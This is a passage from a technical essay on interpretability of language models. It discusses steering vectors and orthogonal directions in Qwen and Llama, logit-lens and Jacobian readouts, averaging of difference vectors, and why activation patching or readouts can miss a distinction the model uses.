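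Another test used added vectors as long as $v$ and compared the models' scores for every possible next token. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved these scores by a distance of 43.7. Also adding the orthogonal vector moved them by a further 40.9, so the outputs with and without it were far from identical.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that 40.9 is still smaller than 57.8, the distance between the scores for $v$ and those for a random vector of the same length. Geometry alone could explain this. Replacing $v$ with a random orthogonal vector makes a change of length $\sqrt2\,\lVert v\rVert$, whereas adding an orthogonal vector to $v$ makes a change of length $\lVert v\rVert$. If the model were equally sensitive to all directions, the ratio of the two distances would be $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71. Qwen's ratios for the five traits were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, between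 0.47 and 0.68, perhaps because Llama is more sensitive to its steering vectors than to random ones.

They also estimated how many directions have no effect, but they used the variation in hidden states across 200 prompts rather than $J$. In Llama, they counted about 60 active dimensions out of 4,096. If each prompt supplies one state, 200 states can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so over 95% of the dimensions would appear inactive in any model of this width. A dimension may also affect the output even if the hidden states do not vary along it, like the dormant coordinate in the subspace illusion.

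The search that found hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code is better evidence against uniqueness. So is Braun's experiment, which used seven types of contrast prompt to make vectors for the same behaviours. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on the prompts, but similar average steering effects. They were not always interchangeable, because two vectors could succeed on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

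The model, the two inputs, the layer and the position still determine the difference vector $h(x^+)-h(x^-)$ uniquely, and adding $n$ would give a different vector. The argument limits the further claim that this vector, or any other that changes formality, is *the* formality direction.

To test whether the direction is the network's only representation of formality, a researcher could project it out of the hidden states and train a new linear probe on what remains. If the new probe still detects formality in new texts, the direction was not the only representation. If the probe fails, the network may still represent formality nonlinearly, in a way a linear probe can't detect.

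### Readable parts that don't affect the output

The difference vector may include a part that $J$ maps to zero. A readout can still describe this part because it processes the vector differently from the model's remaining layers. Suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate of a hidden state, with $J=(1,0)$, while the logit lens scores the token "fried" with the row $(0,1)$. For the difference $(1,2)$, "fried" gets a score of 2, but that score comes entirely from the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the output.

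At the last layer, the logit lens applies almost the same calculation as the model, so this problem mostly disappears. The Jacobian lens reduces it in earlier layers, but only on average over many prompts. Self-interpretation places the vector in another prompt, often at another layer, where the model may respond to a part of the vector it previously ignored. A verbalizer may describe any part of the vector that helps with its training task, whether or not the original model uses that part.

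A part of the vector with no effect on the final output may still affect the layers in between because, as Grant and colleagues point out, a change can alter an intermediate layer's activity and then cancel before the output. Such a change wouldn't undermine a claim about what the network does overall, but it could mislead a researcher studying that intermediate layer.

### When a readout shows nothing

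A distinction can be missing from a readout and still be in the hidden state. In a vocabulary readout, its component along a relevant token may fall below Tuomi's visibility threshold. It may also appear as unfamiliar tokens, and these varied greatly between models trained from different random starting weights. The model might also compute a distinction that it never expresses in its output vocabulary. The logit lens would not show such a distinction with any choice of prompts, and Tuomi leaves open how common this is.

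Averaging can remove a distinction too. If two pairs have the differences $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$, their mean is $(0,1)$, which loses the largest component of both. This would happen if the model represented the same contrast in opposite directions in two contexts. The low directional agreement in some of Braun's datasets shows that a good deal of cancellation occurs in practice. A researcher who finds nothing in a mean difference should also inspect the individual pairs.

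A patch can have little effect even when the model uses the distinction. Replacing the state at "dog" in layer 20 had little effect because Phi-2 had already copied the food meaning to "was". To conclude that the model doesn't use a distinction, a researcher would need to patch other positions and layers, including several at once to reduce the chance of self-repair.

Researchers can test the readout's sensitivity by adding a known distinction to a hidden state and finding the smallest amount that the readout detects. Suppose they add an edibility vector to the cold-dog state, and food words first appear when the vector's length reaches 10. If no food words appear for another pair of prompts, any difference in edibility between those prompts is probably smaller than 10. This limit applies only to edibility in that model at that layer and position, so other distinctions would need their own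 tests.
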